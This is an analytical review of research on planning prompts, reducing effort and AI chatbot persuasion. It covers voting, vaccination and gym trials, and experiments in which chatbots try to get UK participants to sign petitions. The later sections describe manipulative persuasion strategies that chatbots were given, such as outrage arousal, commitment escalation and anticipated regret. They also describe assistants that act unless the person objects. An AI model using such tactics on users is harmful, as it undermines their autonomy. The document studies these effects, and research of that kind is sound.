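One laboratory experiment, also in the review by Prestwich and colleagues, tested this dependence. Participants had to solve puzzles accurately, and some formed a plan to solve them quickly. The researchers also activated the goal of being quick in some participants by slipping words such as "fast" and "rapid" into another task. Participants with both the plan and the activated goal were the fastest, though they did not know the words had affected them. Rogers and colleagues conclude that spelling out when, where and how to act will not help unless people have an intention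 or someone first persuades them to form one.

It is easy to add this to the threshold model. So far, everyone whose value of acting (V) exceeded the cost (c) acted. Suppose instead that only a share q of them follow through, because the rest forget or miss their chance. Then

share acting = q × Φ(μ − c).

Arguments raise μ, reducing effort lowers c, and plans raise q. In the earlier example, acting was worth the effort for 42.1% of supporters and 2.3% of non-supporters. If a plan raises q from 50% to 65%, the share who act grows by 6.3 percentage points among supporters and 0.3 among non-supporters.

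So planning also produces extra acts, almost entirely from supporters, without changing anyone's rating of the cause. This pattern after a chat therefore doesn't show that the chatbot made acting easier, because it may have helped people remember to act. Varying the delay between the chat and the chance to act would help separate the two explanations. When people can act at once, q, the chance that they remember, should already be close to 100%, so helping them remember would add little.

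### What the pooled studies show

The best-known and most favourable estimate of how well plans work comes from a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests with 8,461 participants, which found an average effect of 0.65. In the threshold model, an effect that large would raise the share of people acting from 50% to 74%. Prestwich and colleagues defend the estimate by pointing out that about half of the studies were unpublished, and that these showed effects as large as the published ones. They also note that objective measures of behaviour gave about the same result (0.67) as people's own reports (0.63).

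Still, the tests averaged only about 90 participants, and later meta-analyses of particular behaviours mostly found smaller effects. The effect was 0.51 for healthy eating, 0.29 for cutting down on unhealthy food, and between 0.24 and 0.31 for physical activity. A much larger synthesis, covering 642 tests, found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. The effects were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan. All three fit the mechanism, since the wording and rehearsal should strengthen the link between cue and response, and motivation supplies the goal.

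The measured effect of planning also depends on how researchers measure behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) cites a review of health behaviour in which planning had effects of 0.14 to 0.37 on objective measures and 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reports. This conflicts with the 2006 analysis, in which the two kinds of measure agreed closely. People who have just written down a plan to exercise may be reluctant to admit they didn't follow it, so the objective figures deserve more trust.

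Small studies are another source of inflation. Their results vary a lot by chance, so if researchers mainly publish encouraging results, the small studies that get published will show larger effects than the big ones. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) pooled 52 effects from studies with 12,957 children and found an average effect of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41). Half of the samples had fewer than 48 children, and the less precise studies tended to show larger effects.

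How much to subtract is unclear. One correction method, which estimates what a study of perfect precision would find, cut the effect to 0.15. Another, which models the chance that a disappointing result goes unpublished, gave 0.38 and no significant sign of selective publication. Leaving out the outliers gave 0.18. All three estimates are positive, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. The effect was also larger in studies of younger children, so it may differ in adults.

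Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis covered 24 studies of a technique in which people picture a wish coming true, picture the main obstacle in themselves or their surroundings, and then make an if-then plan for the obstacle. The average effect was 0.34, but two large trials in online courses, which had 87% of all the participants, found effects of only 0.09 and 0.06. Both trials used written exercises online, whereas in many of the small studies an experimenter worked with people face to face, and studies that did this found larger effects on average. The difference between the large and small studies may therefore partly reflect how the technique was delivered, and not only which results were published.

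A chatbot can ask follow-up questions and reject a vague plan, as a human experimenter would, but users may take it no more seriously than a web form.

### The 2008 voting-plan experiment

The largest and most influential field test of planning looked at voting, which matters politically and can be verified in public records. *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2010) studied 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania before the state's 2008 presidential primary. The study excluded households with more than three registered Democrats. It also excluded people who had voted in more than one primary since 2000, because regular voters would turn out anyway.

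The researchers randomly assigned households to one of three telephone scripts or to no call. In the standard script, callers reminded people of the election and of their duty to vote. In the second, they also asked whether people intended to vote. The planning script included all of this, and callers then asked what time people would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing just beforehand. A commercial phone bank made the calls from the Saturday to the Monday before the election, and the researchers later checked official records to see who had voted.

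Turnout was 42.9% in the control group and 43.8% among people assigned to the planning script, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. But the phone bank reached only 23.0% of the planning group. If unanswered calls have no effect, the whole difference came from the people who answered, and dividing it by the share reached gives an effect of 4.1 percentage points among them. By comparison, completed calls from commercial phone banks raised turnout by an average of 1.0 percentage point in 28 earlier experiments.

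The table gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to differ from the true value by chance, and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

| Script | Everyone assigned | People reached | Reached, one-voter households | Reached, households with two or three voters |
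|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder | −0.1 (0.4) | −0.2 (1.5) | −0.7 (2.1) | 0.3 (2.1) |
| Reminder and question about intention | 0.5 (0.4) | 2.0 (1.5) | 1.1 (2.1) | 3.0 (2.1) |
| Reminder, intention and planning questions | 0.9 (0.4) | 4.1 (1.7) | 9.1 (2.3) | −1.5 (2.4) |

Despite the enormous sample, the overall estimate of 4.1 percentage points is not very precise, with an interval from a little under 1 to about 7.5. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the planning questions. Rogers and colleagues later wrote that these questions made the calls more than twice as effective, as the comparison of 4.1 with 2.0 suggests, but Nickerson and Rogers themselves say they could not separate the effect of planning from the effect of asking about intentions.

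The evidence for planning comes from people who were the only eligible voter in their household. Among them, the planning script raised turnout by 2.0 percentage points across everyone assigned to it (standard error 0.5) and by 9.1 points among those reached, significantly more than either of the other scripts. It had no detectable effect in larger households. The estimates for people reached in the two types of household differ by about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers had not predicted this difference and found it only in the data.

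Their explanation is that people who live with other voters talk about the election and make plans without prompting. They had some evidence for this, since 22.4% of people in one-voter households said they did not know when asked what time they would vote, compared with 18.0% in larger households. The answers to the other two questions differed in the same direction.

That difference looks too small to explain the result on its own. If the script worked only on people without a plan, and worked equally well on all of them, an effect of 9.1 pp in one-voter households would imply about 7 pp in larger ones, but the estimate there was −1.5 pp. Perhaps many people who lived alone made up a time when asked on the phone, so that "don't know" answers understate how many lacked a plan. People in larger households may also have already been reminding one another on the day. Nickerson and Rogers suggest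 only that spontaneous planning may partly explain the result, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

### Other elections, and the role of information

Evidence from other elections is mixed. *Nudging Turnout* (Goldstein, Imai and colleagues, 2008) found that asking people how they intended to vote raised turnout in randomised experiments around the 2005 German federal election and the 2006 US midterms, whether the election was days or months away. But *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout* (2018) described the result of the 2008 Pennsylvania primary experiment as largely unreplicated.

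That paper reports an online experiment during the 2015 Canadian federal election. Planning questions raised turnout only among people who had also received information on how to vote, including the requirements and the available methods, and the increase in that group was sizable. This makes sense, since someone who decides to vote after work will still fail if they go to the wrong place or arrive without the right documents.

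An early vaccination study at Yale University, which Rogers and colleagues describe, also combined the two. When researchers encouraged final-year students to get a tetanus shot, 3% got one. When they also had students pick a convenient time from their weekly schedule, and gave them a list of clinic hours and a campus map, 28% did. The study can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the list and map.

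Giving people both information and a plan does not reliably get them to act either. In *2018 Ballotready "make a plan to vote" impact analysis*, Cantoni, Jo and Smith tested a website that offered both. They recruited 119,211 people through Facebook adverts before the 2018 US midterm elections and matched 66,195 of them to voter records. Roughly half the site's visitors saw an ordinary page about the candidates. The rest saw the opening hours and location of their polling station, chose a time to vote and could sign up for a reminder. Turnout was almost identical in the two groups. The estimated gains were between 0.03 and 0.13 percentage points, and none was statistically significant.

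Cantoni and colleagues estimate that 70% to 75% of people offered the tool tried its main features, so lack of interest can't explain much. Turnout in the sample was 74%, far above the midterm average, so perhaps most of these people needed no help. But even for the least likely voters, the estimated gain was only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. The researchers could usually match visitors only by address, which mixes them up with other household members and dilutes any effect, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

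### The gym trial

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) report the most instructive failure of planning in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*. They paid 877 members of a gym in the American Midwest $20 each to fill in an online form. The planning group went through the next two weeks day by day and ticked the hour of each workout they planned. They could also have the workouts sent to them as calendar invitations. The control group filled in the same kind of form about the previous two weeks. The researchers then measured attendance from electronic check-in records.

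Members of the planning group made an average of 2.3 visits in the two weeks, and the control group made 2.6. After adjustment for earlier attendance and other characteristics, the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2%. This makes the result more informative than many null results, which are too imprecise to show anything.

The members had taken the exercise seriously. Nine in ten planned at least one visit, and they were more than twice as likely to turn up on a day they had planned as on another day. But people ticked the days on which they were likely to go anyway, so anyone who looked only at the planning group would have wrongly concluded that plans work. Similarly, if transcripts of AI conversations show that people who agreed on a time and place with the chatbot were more likely to act, we can't tell without a control group whether the plan helped or those people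 were going to act anyway.

Carrera and colleagues offer several reasons why planning helped with voting and vaccination but not with gym visits. A person who misses Tuesday's workout can go on Wednesday, so no single moment feels like the last chance. Many members have routines that a planning form won't change. Members also planned far too many visits, 7.0 on average, and made a third of them. With so many plans, each cue may bring its action to mind less strongly, and falling behind may discourage people.

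The planning exercise was also minimal. Members chose days and hours but did not write if-then sentences, rehearse them or consider what might get in the way. Carrera and colleagues accept that a more elaborate exercise could work. However, the Pennsylvania callers did not use if-then sentences either, and other large trials of planning for repeated exercise also found no effect.

A trial of flu vaccination supports the idea that planning prompts help more when people have less time to act. As Rogers and colleagues recount, a health company sent letters about free workplace clinics to more than 3,000 employees. Some letters had a box for writing down a date and time. The box raised vaccination from 33% to 37% overall, but by 8 percentage points at workplaces where the clinic was open for only one day. In a similar trial with nearly 12,000 people who were overdue for a colonoscopy, a note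 with blanks for the doctor, clinic and date raised the share who had one from 6.2% to 7.2%.

The threshold model converts these results to d, the scale used in the meta-analyses. The voting figures assume that people who answered the phone would otherwise have voted at the same rate as the control group.

| Field trial | Without planning prompt | With planning prompt | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
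| Voting, people reached by phone | 42.9% | 47.0% | 0.10 |
| Voting, people reached in one-voter households | 40.7% | 49.8% | 0.23 |
| Flu vaccination, all clinics | 33% | 37% | 0.11 |
| Flu vaccination, one-day clinics | 30% | 38% | 0.22 |
| Colonoscopy | 6.2% | 7.2% | 0.08 |
| Voting, online planning tool | 74% | 74% | 0.00 |
| Gym visits in two weeks | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.1 |

Outside the laboratory, a cheap planning prompt has an effect of about 0.1, rising to about 0.2 where people have one chance to act or perhaps no one to plan with. Both figures are well below 0.65. The prompt can still be worthwhile, because adding a box to a letter costs almost nothing, and a chatbot could offer a plan to millions of people at little extra expense.

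### What a plan leaves unchanged

Political scientists usually count the cost of voting as the time it takes to get to the polling place. Discussing their experiment, Nickerson and Rogers note that a plan makes people more likely to set aside that time, but does not shorten it.

Whether planning belongs with "making it easier" therefore depends on whether the effort of acting includes planning and attention. If it does, a plan reduces that effort by moving the thinking to a quieter moment, though the act itself still takes the same work.

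A petition at the end of a chat is a poor test of planning, because the person has had no time to forget. Rogers and colleagues say that planning prompts can be unnecessary when an intention is simple to carry out, and signing a short form is among the simplest political actions. The petition experiments still included an arm in which the chatbot used if-then plans. A fairer test would have the chatbot discuss something that people can do only once, several days later, such as attending a public meeting or voting.

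## Removing the effort, from paper forms to AI assistants

An if-then plan may get someone to start on a form, but it doesn't reduce the work the way filling in half the form for them does. Long before chatbots existed, researchers compared reducing people's work with informing and persuading them, and their experiments give some idea of what an AI assistant could add.

### Tetanus shots and college forms

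In the classic Yale tetanus study, *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) varied how frightening a message about tetanus was and, separately, whether students got a general recommendation or a specific plan for getting the shot. More fear made students more favourable to the shot and strengthened their intention to have it, but no more of them got it. The specific plan did get more students to go, and the 3% and 28% figures given earlier come from this result. But the plan worked only if the message had alarmed students at least a little.

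The formula share acting = q × Φ(μ − c) shows how fear could strengthen intentions without visibly increasing vaccinations. If only 5% of the students who want a shot follow through, a message that raises the share who want one from 50% to 70% adds just one percentage point to vaccinations, which most experiments would miss. If half followed through, the same message would add 10 points.

The study is weak evidence about effort, though, because students received the map and clinic hours together with a plan. Final-year students presumably already knew where the health centre was, so the map can't have saved them much effort. Later research does little to resolve this. According to *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, as few as six studies in nearly 70 years of research on fear appeals had assigned participants at random, measured behaviour, and varied the threat independently of people's ability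 to deal with it.

A trial of help with college aid forms removed much more work. American students who want federal money for college must submit a long form about their family's finances, much of which repeats the tax return. The economist Eric Bettinger and colleagues ran the trial in offices of H&R Block, a chain of tax preparers. For one group of families, the preparer filled in the aid form using the tax return and estimated how much aid they could get. A second group got the estimate but no help with the form. The estimate alone made no detectable difference, but help with the form increased college enrolment.

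J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, summarises the trial in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*. The help cost about $88 per participant, or $1,100 for each additional student who enrolled among those who still depended on their parents. Dividing $88 by $1,100 gives an increase in enrolment of 8 percentage points. Among independent adults, each additional student cost $5,833 in the first year, which implies an increase of only 1.5 points. Adults who support themselves may have a job, children or rent to worry about, so the form was probably a smaller part of what kept them out of college.

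This is good evidence that paperwork can stop people from doing something they want to do, even when they know what they stand to gain. But the tax preparers also made college cheaper, because a completed aid form, unlike a completed petition form, brings in money. The 8 points therefore don't measure the effect of saved effort alone.

### A ranking of interventions

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) gathers meta-analyses from many fields and sorts them by what each intervention was meant to change. It reports the effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of acting are the share of people who act divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio divides the treatment group's odds by the control group's. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

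The table shows some of the averages. The last column converts them into the share of people who would act if 30% of the control group did.

| Target of the intervention | Average odds ratio | Share acting, up from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 32% |
| General attitudes | 1.35 | 37% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 38% |
| Monitoring and reminders | 1.90 | 45% |
| Skills for the particular act, including if-then plans | 1.99 | 46% |
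| Attitudes towards the act | 2.09 | 47% |
| Social support | 2.53 | 52% |
| Access | 4.89 | 68% |

Knowledge ranks lowest. Education about climate change had an effect of d = 0.09 on behaviour, and information about vaccines had an odds ratio of 1.04 for getting vaccinated. Correcting vaccine misinformation did no better (0.94). Access ranks highest. Measures such as free transport to vaccination sites and sites closer to people's homes together doubled vaccination coverage. All the vaccine figures come from a meta-analysis that was still unpublished.

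Albarracín and colleagues conclude that policymakers should help people get round obstacles instead of trying to change what they know and believe. They also warn that an intervention may work through something other than its named target. Telling people that their neighbours use less energy, for example, may change their sense of what is normal, but it may also make saving energy seem more attractive. The same could be true of improving access, since a new vaccination site saves people a journey but also reminds them of the vaccine when they walk past.

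Access is a mixed category too. It covers making organ donation the default (d = 0.68), giving women small business loans, which had no effect on their control over household spending (−0.01), and taxing alcohol (odds ratio 5.92). The tax result shows that people respond to costs, but not how much they would respond to an assistant that saves them twenty minutes. The average of 4.89 is therefore a poor forecast of what an AI assistant could achieve.

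Not all interventions aimed at changing minds rank low. Those aimed at attitudes towards the act did slightly better than those aimed at skills, and much better than those aimed at general attitudes, as Ajzen's theory would predict. However, these programmes usually include other elements, such as social norms and confidence, so attitudes may not account for the whole effect.

The biggest problem with applying the ranking to chatbots is that its knowledge category consists largely of teaching. A chatbot that spends ten minutes answering someone's own objections may change more minds than a school lesson about the climate, and so have more effect on behaviour. But changing a belief doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. Some interventions teach students that their abilities can grow, and even in the experiments where students came to believe this, the effect on their academic performance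 was only 0.04.

### When intentions rise but vaccinations don't

The ranking compares interventions that different researchers tested on different people and behaviours. A set of trials at UCLA Health, a large Californian health system, tested several approaches side by side. In autumn 2022, researchers randomly assigned patients to one of 14 text messages about the new COVID-19 booster, or to no message. The analysis included 314,824 patients. Among those who received no message, 12.4% got the booster within four weeks. The messages raised this rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

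The researchers designed some of the messages to change beliefs, for example about how the new booster differed from earlier vaccines or how severe COVID-19 could be. In an online experiment with 1,774 people, these messages raised intentions to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a plain message. Among patients, they did not detectably increase vaccinations over the plain message. The largest estimated gain was 0.3 percentage points, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.9 points.

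That is less than the research on intentions would suggest. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, intentions rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Behaviour usually changes about half as much, and a change of 0.1 standard deviations would have added roughly 2 percentage points to vaccinations. All the messages, including the plain one, had links for booking an appointment, so a lack of practical help doesn't easily explain the missing effect. Perhaps patients read a text message less carefully than paid participants read a survey, or had already made up their minds about boosters.

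Another of the trials tested whether making the booster seem more convenient was enough to get more patients to come in. Some messages pointed out that patients could get a flu shot on the same visit. People in an online experiment found the combination far more convenient after reading this (by 1.7 points out of 7), and 85% of the behavioural scientists surveyed expected one of these messages to work best. Yet the messages brought in no more patients than a simple reminder. This counts against the idea that a persuader can get people to act just by telling them that acting is easy, although patients who didn't want a flu shot had nothing to gain from combining the two.

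Saving people a little actual effort did seem to help. Some messages linked to one pharmacy chain's booking page, while otherwise similar ones linked to a website listing many places that offered the booster. The direct link raised vaccinations by 0.5 percentage points more than the link to the list, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

These trials give reason for caution about health chatbot studies that measure only intentions. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), 915 US adults who had never had bowel cancer screening received an AI-written message, a chat with an AI, material by medical experts or nothing. The two AI versions raised intentions to take a stool test by 12.9 to 13.8 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the experts' material. The chat took three minutes longer than the message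 but was not detectably better. The study did not track how many participants went on to take the test.

### Finding out what to do and making a plan

An AI assistant can find out what a person has to do, write a plan, draft a letter, fill in a form and carry out the act for them.

The direct link to a pharmacy is a simple version of the first. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested a more elaborate version in a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults. To prepare for a doctor's appointment, participants used either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of an AI agent that led them through a series of steps. Those who used an agent were more likely to feel prepared and to feel confident about what to ask.

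Everyone in this trial talked with an AI, so conversation alone can't explain the difference. But clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health, so the agents may have both given people more useful information and left them less to work out. Participants answered the survey straight after the chat, so their answers can't show whether they later asked the doctor their questions.

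Researchers have studied the planning step in most detail. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026), 543 people each set a personal goal, such as running a marathon, with one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions. The second led people through the process with a script, and the other three added AI-generated suggestions, AI feedback on what the person had written, or both.

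In Schimpf and colleagues' study, guidance and feedback led to better goals and better if-then plans, but did not make people more committed to their goals or more determined to carry out their plans. This matches earlier findings that planning hardly changes intentions. The suggestions had no effect on the main outcomes, which is some evidence against the idea that an assistant helps by saving work. A suggestion gives people an example to copy, whereas feedback prompts them to improve their own plan, so perhaps people need to do some of the thinking themselves. The study assessed the plans rather than what people did with them, so a plan that took less effort to write might still be just as useful.

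There is less evidence about whether people carry out such plans. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Negative Cycles*, had 20 people keep a voice journal for 15 days and make if-then plans for situations they kept regretting. Those who answered structured questions about their emotions carried out more plans than those who reflected freely. With ten people in each group, this result is only suggestive. The study also doesn't test planning itself, because both groups made plans. Schimpf and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, in which people with a chatbot coach achieved their goals about as well as people with a human coach, and both groups did better than people who received only information. But coaching combines encouragement, conversation and planning, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

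### An exercise coach with and without the conversation

One small trial comes close to separating the effect of conversation from that of practical tools. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) built an exercise app with goal setting, weekly plans, activity tracking and notifications, along with an AI coach that discussed people's goals and personalised the rest of the app. They randomly assigned 54 people to use the app with or without the AI for four weeks, and measured their activity with wearable devices.

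Both groups became more active, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. People with the AI coach spent more than five times as long in the app. They also ended up believing more strongly that their activity was good for them, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. They completed a slightly higher share of their planned activities, but did not clearly exercise more than the other group.

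The trial can't establish that the tools changed behaviour and the conversation changed minds, although its results look that way. That pattern would fit well with the idea that AI persuaders work by making action easier. Jörke and colleagues did not design the trial to detect differences in activity between the groups, and with 54 people it could easily have missed a useful one. They also had no group without an app, so the increase in activity in both groups may partly reflect the enthusiasm of people who had just joined an exercise study. They suggest that the change in mindset could lead to more activity after the four weeks. The trial also can't isolate the effect of the tools, because both groups had them and only the AI varied. To do that, researchers would have to keep the coach and remove the plans and reminders.

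### Advice on how to act

Telling people exactly what to do is different from doing some of it for them, though the two are easy to confuse. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested four ways of encouraging people to use less single-use plastic, in a fixed text or in a chat of up to five rounds. The action-oriented approach gave direct recommendations and aimed to make sustainable behaviour seem more manageable. Among the 1,129 people in the analysis, it had no significant effect on reported behaviour, intentions or choices between products.

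The other approaches hardly worked either. The analysis found two small effects, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.034, but with so many outcomes and conditions, two such results could easily arise by chance. The experiment is also a poor test of practical help. The action-oriented chatbot gave advice, but people still had to find the refill shop and remember the bottle. The main behavioural question was about people's existing use of plastic, which can't change during a chat, and Doudkin and colleagues did not expect it to.

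In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 576 people chose between pairs of everyday products at the same price, one with less packaging than the other. Most then discussed sustainability with a text chatbot or with one of four animated talking characters, including a beluga whale, before choosing again. People who had talked with a character picked 0.4 to 0.6 more of the four low-packaging products than those who had talked with nobody. The text chatbot made no difference. Nobody bought anything, and none of the AI systems changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause.

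The easiest character to interpret is an ordinary, unnamed woman, because she had the same facts as the text chatbot and no story of her own. She shifted product choices by 0.4 without a detectable change in people's environmental attitudes. Choosing either product took one click in every group, so reduced effort can't explain the shift, as it might for a similar pattern in the petition experiments. Something about a visible, speaking character must have influenced the choices, perhaps by keeping the topic in mind or by making people feel watched. Behaviour can therefore change without a detectable change in general attitudes, even when an AI hasn't made acting easier.

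### Drafting, filling in and carrying out

The AI did not complete a document or a transaction for anyone in any of these experiments, so the college-aid trial, the research on defaults and the threshold model are better guides to the last three steps.

In the earlier example, writing to a member of parliament took 1.5 units of effort, and 24% of supporters would do it. If a finished draft removed two-thirds of that effort, 62% would. For a petition that takes 0.1 units, the same proportional saving raises the share only from 76% to 78%. The numbers are made up, but they show why practical help could appear useless in a study of one-click petitions and useful in a study of letters.

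A draft may also change the sender's mind. A letter in favour of electoral reform is a short argument for it, and the sender is likely to read it before sending it. The *Levers* experiments showed that even a short text can change opinions. So if people given a draft send more letters than people without one, the extra letters may come from persuasion as well as saved effort. A fair comparison group would read the same text as an essay and then have to write their own letter.

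The main attraction of using AI to help with forms is its lower price. J-PAL reports that the researchers expected the college-aid programme to cost less in a more automated setting. If an AI could provide the same help for $1 with the same 8-point effect, each additional student would cost $12.50 instead of $1,100. But the effect might well be smaller, because the families were already sitting in an office with their financial papers and a professional they had chosen to trust. An AI assistant would first have to persuade people to hand over the same information.

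When an assistant carries out the whole act, the person only has to say yes. In the threshold model, removing all the effort raises the share of supporters who sign from 42% to 79%, and the share of non-supporters from 2% to 16%. The shares could be higher still if the assistant goes ahead unless the person objects, as with opt-out organ donation. A signature that takes only a "yes, go ahead" is almost the same as a statement of intention, so it shows less commitment than a behavioural outcome is supposed to.

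Such an assistant would also make persuasion more powerful. The table compares the effect of the same change of mind in two situations. In the first, acting takes 1 unit of effort, and only half of those who want to act follow through. In the second, the assistant acts as soon as the person agrees, so the person doesn't have to make any effort or remember to act.

| Group | Change of mind | Extra acts when people do the work | Extra acts when the assistant does it |
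|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | V up by 0.3 | 6.0 pp | 7.6 pp |
| Non-supporters | V up by 0.6 | 2.9 pp | 18.6 pp |

Most of the difference is among non-supporters, because many more of them are close to the threshold for signing once the effort is gone. They then produce the most extra signatures, and their opinions also move furthest. An experiment in which people have to fill in a form themselves could therefore underestimate how much an argument will change behaviour when the chatbot can also submit the form.

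## The petition experiments

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, people had to fill in the form themselves. Far more did after a persuasive chat than after a neutral one, but their ratings of the petition rose only slightly. The researchers concluded that changing someone's mind and getting them to act are probably separate processes. Their data support a weaker conclusion, and provide almost no evidence that the chatbots made signing easier.

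### Two studies and ten petitions

The researchers ran one study in September 2025, with 8,000 participants in the final analysis, and another in March 2026, with 9,950. They recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each study used eight real petitions, six of which appeared in both, and software assigned each person one at random. The petitions' aims included stopping banks from funding fossil fuels, letting asylum seekers work, opposing facial recognition, protecting trees and continuing care for children with disabilities. Few people are likely to firmly oppose causes like the last two, so many participants may have been fairly close to signing before the chat began.

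After the chat and the second round of ratings, the petition form opened in a pop-up window. Names and email addresses went to the campaign group's website, and the researchers did not store them. A control participant might discuss artificial sweeteners with an AI for several minutes and then see a petition about the treatment of mother pigs.

In the September study, the researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told some of the persuasive chatbots to give information about the petition's subject and others about the organisation behind it. The rest received a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. In March, they used GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared eight strategies. They tested each strategy on about 1,000 people and gave about 2,000 others a control chat.

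The 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people, so some took part more than once. If nobody took part twice in the same study, returning participants made up nearly a third of the March sample. They had already read an explanation of the research at the end of the September study. Random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups, so they can't have created the difference between persuasive and neutral chats. But the March results partly describe people who had reason to suspect the chatbot's purpose.

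Dropout is unlikely to have seriously biased the results. After learning which chat they had, 4.0% of participants left the September study and 2.9% left the March study, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed by model or strategy.

### The eight strategies

The table describes the strategies in the March study. The last column gives the part of the threshold model that each strategy seems most likely to affect. As before, V is the value a person places on acting, c is the effort that acting takes, and q is the share of people who follow through when acting is worth the effort to them.

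| Strategy | What the chatbot had to do | Most likely target |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | V, through the cause |
| If-then plans | Help the person settle when, where and how to act | q |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | V, through the act |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | V, through the act |
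| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | V, through the act |
| Issue information | Present new facts and expert findings about the issue | V, through the cause |
| Impact-efficacy information | Give evidence of what one person's act achieves | V, through the act |
| All combined | Read descriptions of the other seven and use any or none of them | Any of these |

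None of the strategies targets c. A chatbot was free to say whatever might get a signature, so it could have mentioned that the form was short, but the researchers did not assign any group to hear this.

Ratings of the petition may not capture changes of the "V, through the act" kind, such as when someone starts to see herself as a person who follows through on her principles.

### Signing, giving and clicking

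The persuasive chats increased signing over the control chats by 12.8 percentage points in the September study and by 19.7 points in March. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to have moved the March estimate by more than two or three points.

It isn't clear why the effect grew. The March study had two newer models, two different petitions and strategies meant to prompt action, and any of these could be responsible. The strategies probably don't explain all of the growth, because even the chatbots that gave facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points in March, 3.4 points more than the average persuasive chat did in September.

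The September participants could also help the campaign group with money or effort. They received a random bonus of between £0.50 and £4 and could donate any part of it. They could also do a tedious clicking task that earned the group 3p per click, up to £3 (100 clicks). Finally, they could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities.

Persuasive chats had smaller effects on donating and clicking than on signing. These comparisons are rough because a signature is a yes-or-no outcome, while donations and clicks come in amounts. Still, the chatbot's main task was to get a signature, so donating and clicking provide something like the spillover test described earlier. The spillover is evidence that the chats changed how people felt about the cause or the organisation. The larger effect on signing suggests that something specific to the petition also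 mattered, or simply that signing was easier and more people were close to doing it.

Ratings also rose, by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the average rating rose by less than a quarter of a point. It seems odd that such a small shift would accompany an extra 20 signatures per hundred people.

### Did the chats that changed opinions most get the most signatures?

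Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much the chats in each experimental condition moved ratings and raised signing, then checked whether the conditions that moved ratings more also raised signing more. There were 15 conditions in September, presumably the five models times the three kinds of prompt, and eight in March, one for each strategy. The researchers also asked participants how much they had learned from the chat.

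The table gives the correlations. The brackets contain approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the correlation r and the number of conditions n with the standard formula

½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3),

and converted back to the scale of r.

| Correlation across conditions | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
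| Self-reported learning and effect on attitudes | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Self-reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

People are most likely to remember the result in the top row, but it is the weakest evidence in the table. Thousands of people took part, but for this question each condition counts as one observation, and eight observations are compatible with a strong positive or a strong negative correlation. Pooling the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51, which includes a moderate link between changing opinions and getting signatures. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the formula treats the conditions as independent even though some of them shared a model or a prompt.

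Noise also pulls these correlations towards zero. If about 40% of the 1,000 people in each persuasive arm signed in March, chance would typically move each arm's signing rate by 1.5 percentage points. The strategies had such similar effects that noise of this size could account for up to half of the variation between them. Even if opinion change perfectly predicted the true effects on signing, the observed correlation would then be only about 0.7. The March interval reaches 0.79, so it doesn't quite exclude a perfect link.

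The comparison with self-reported learning is much better evidence. In both studies, conditions in which people said they had learned more produced larger changes in opinion but not more signatures. In the September study, the intervals for the two correlations don't overlap. Noise in the signing estimates could weaken a correlation of 0.87 but is unlikely to turn it into −0.15, unless the 15 conditions hardly differed in their true effects on signing.

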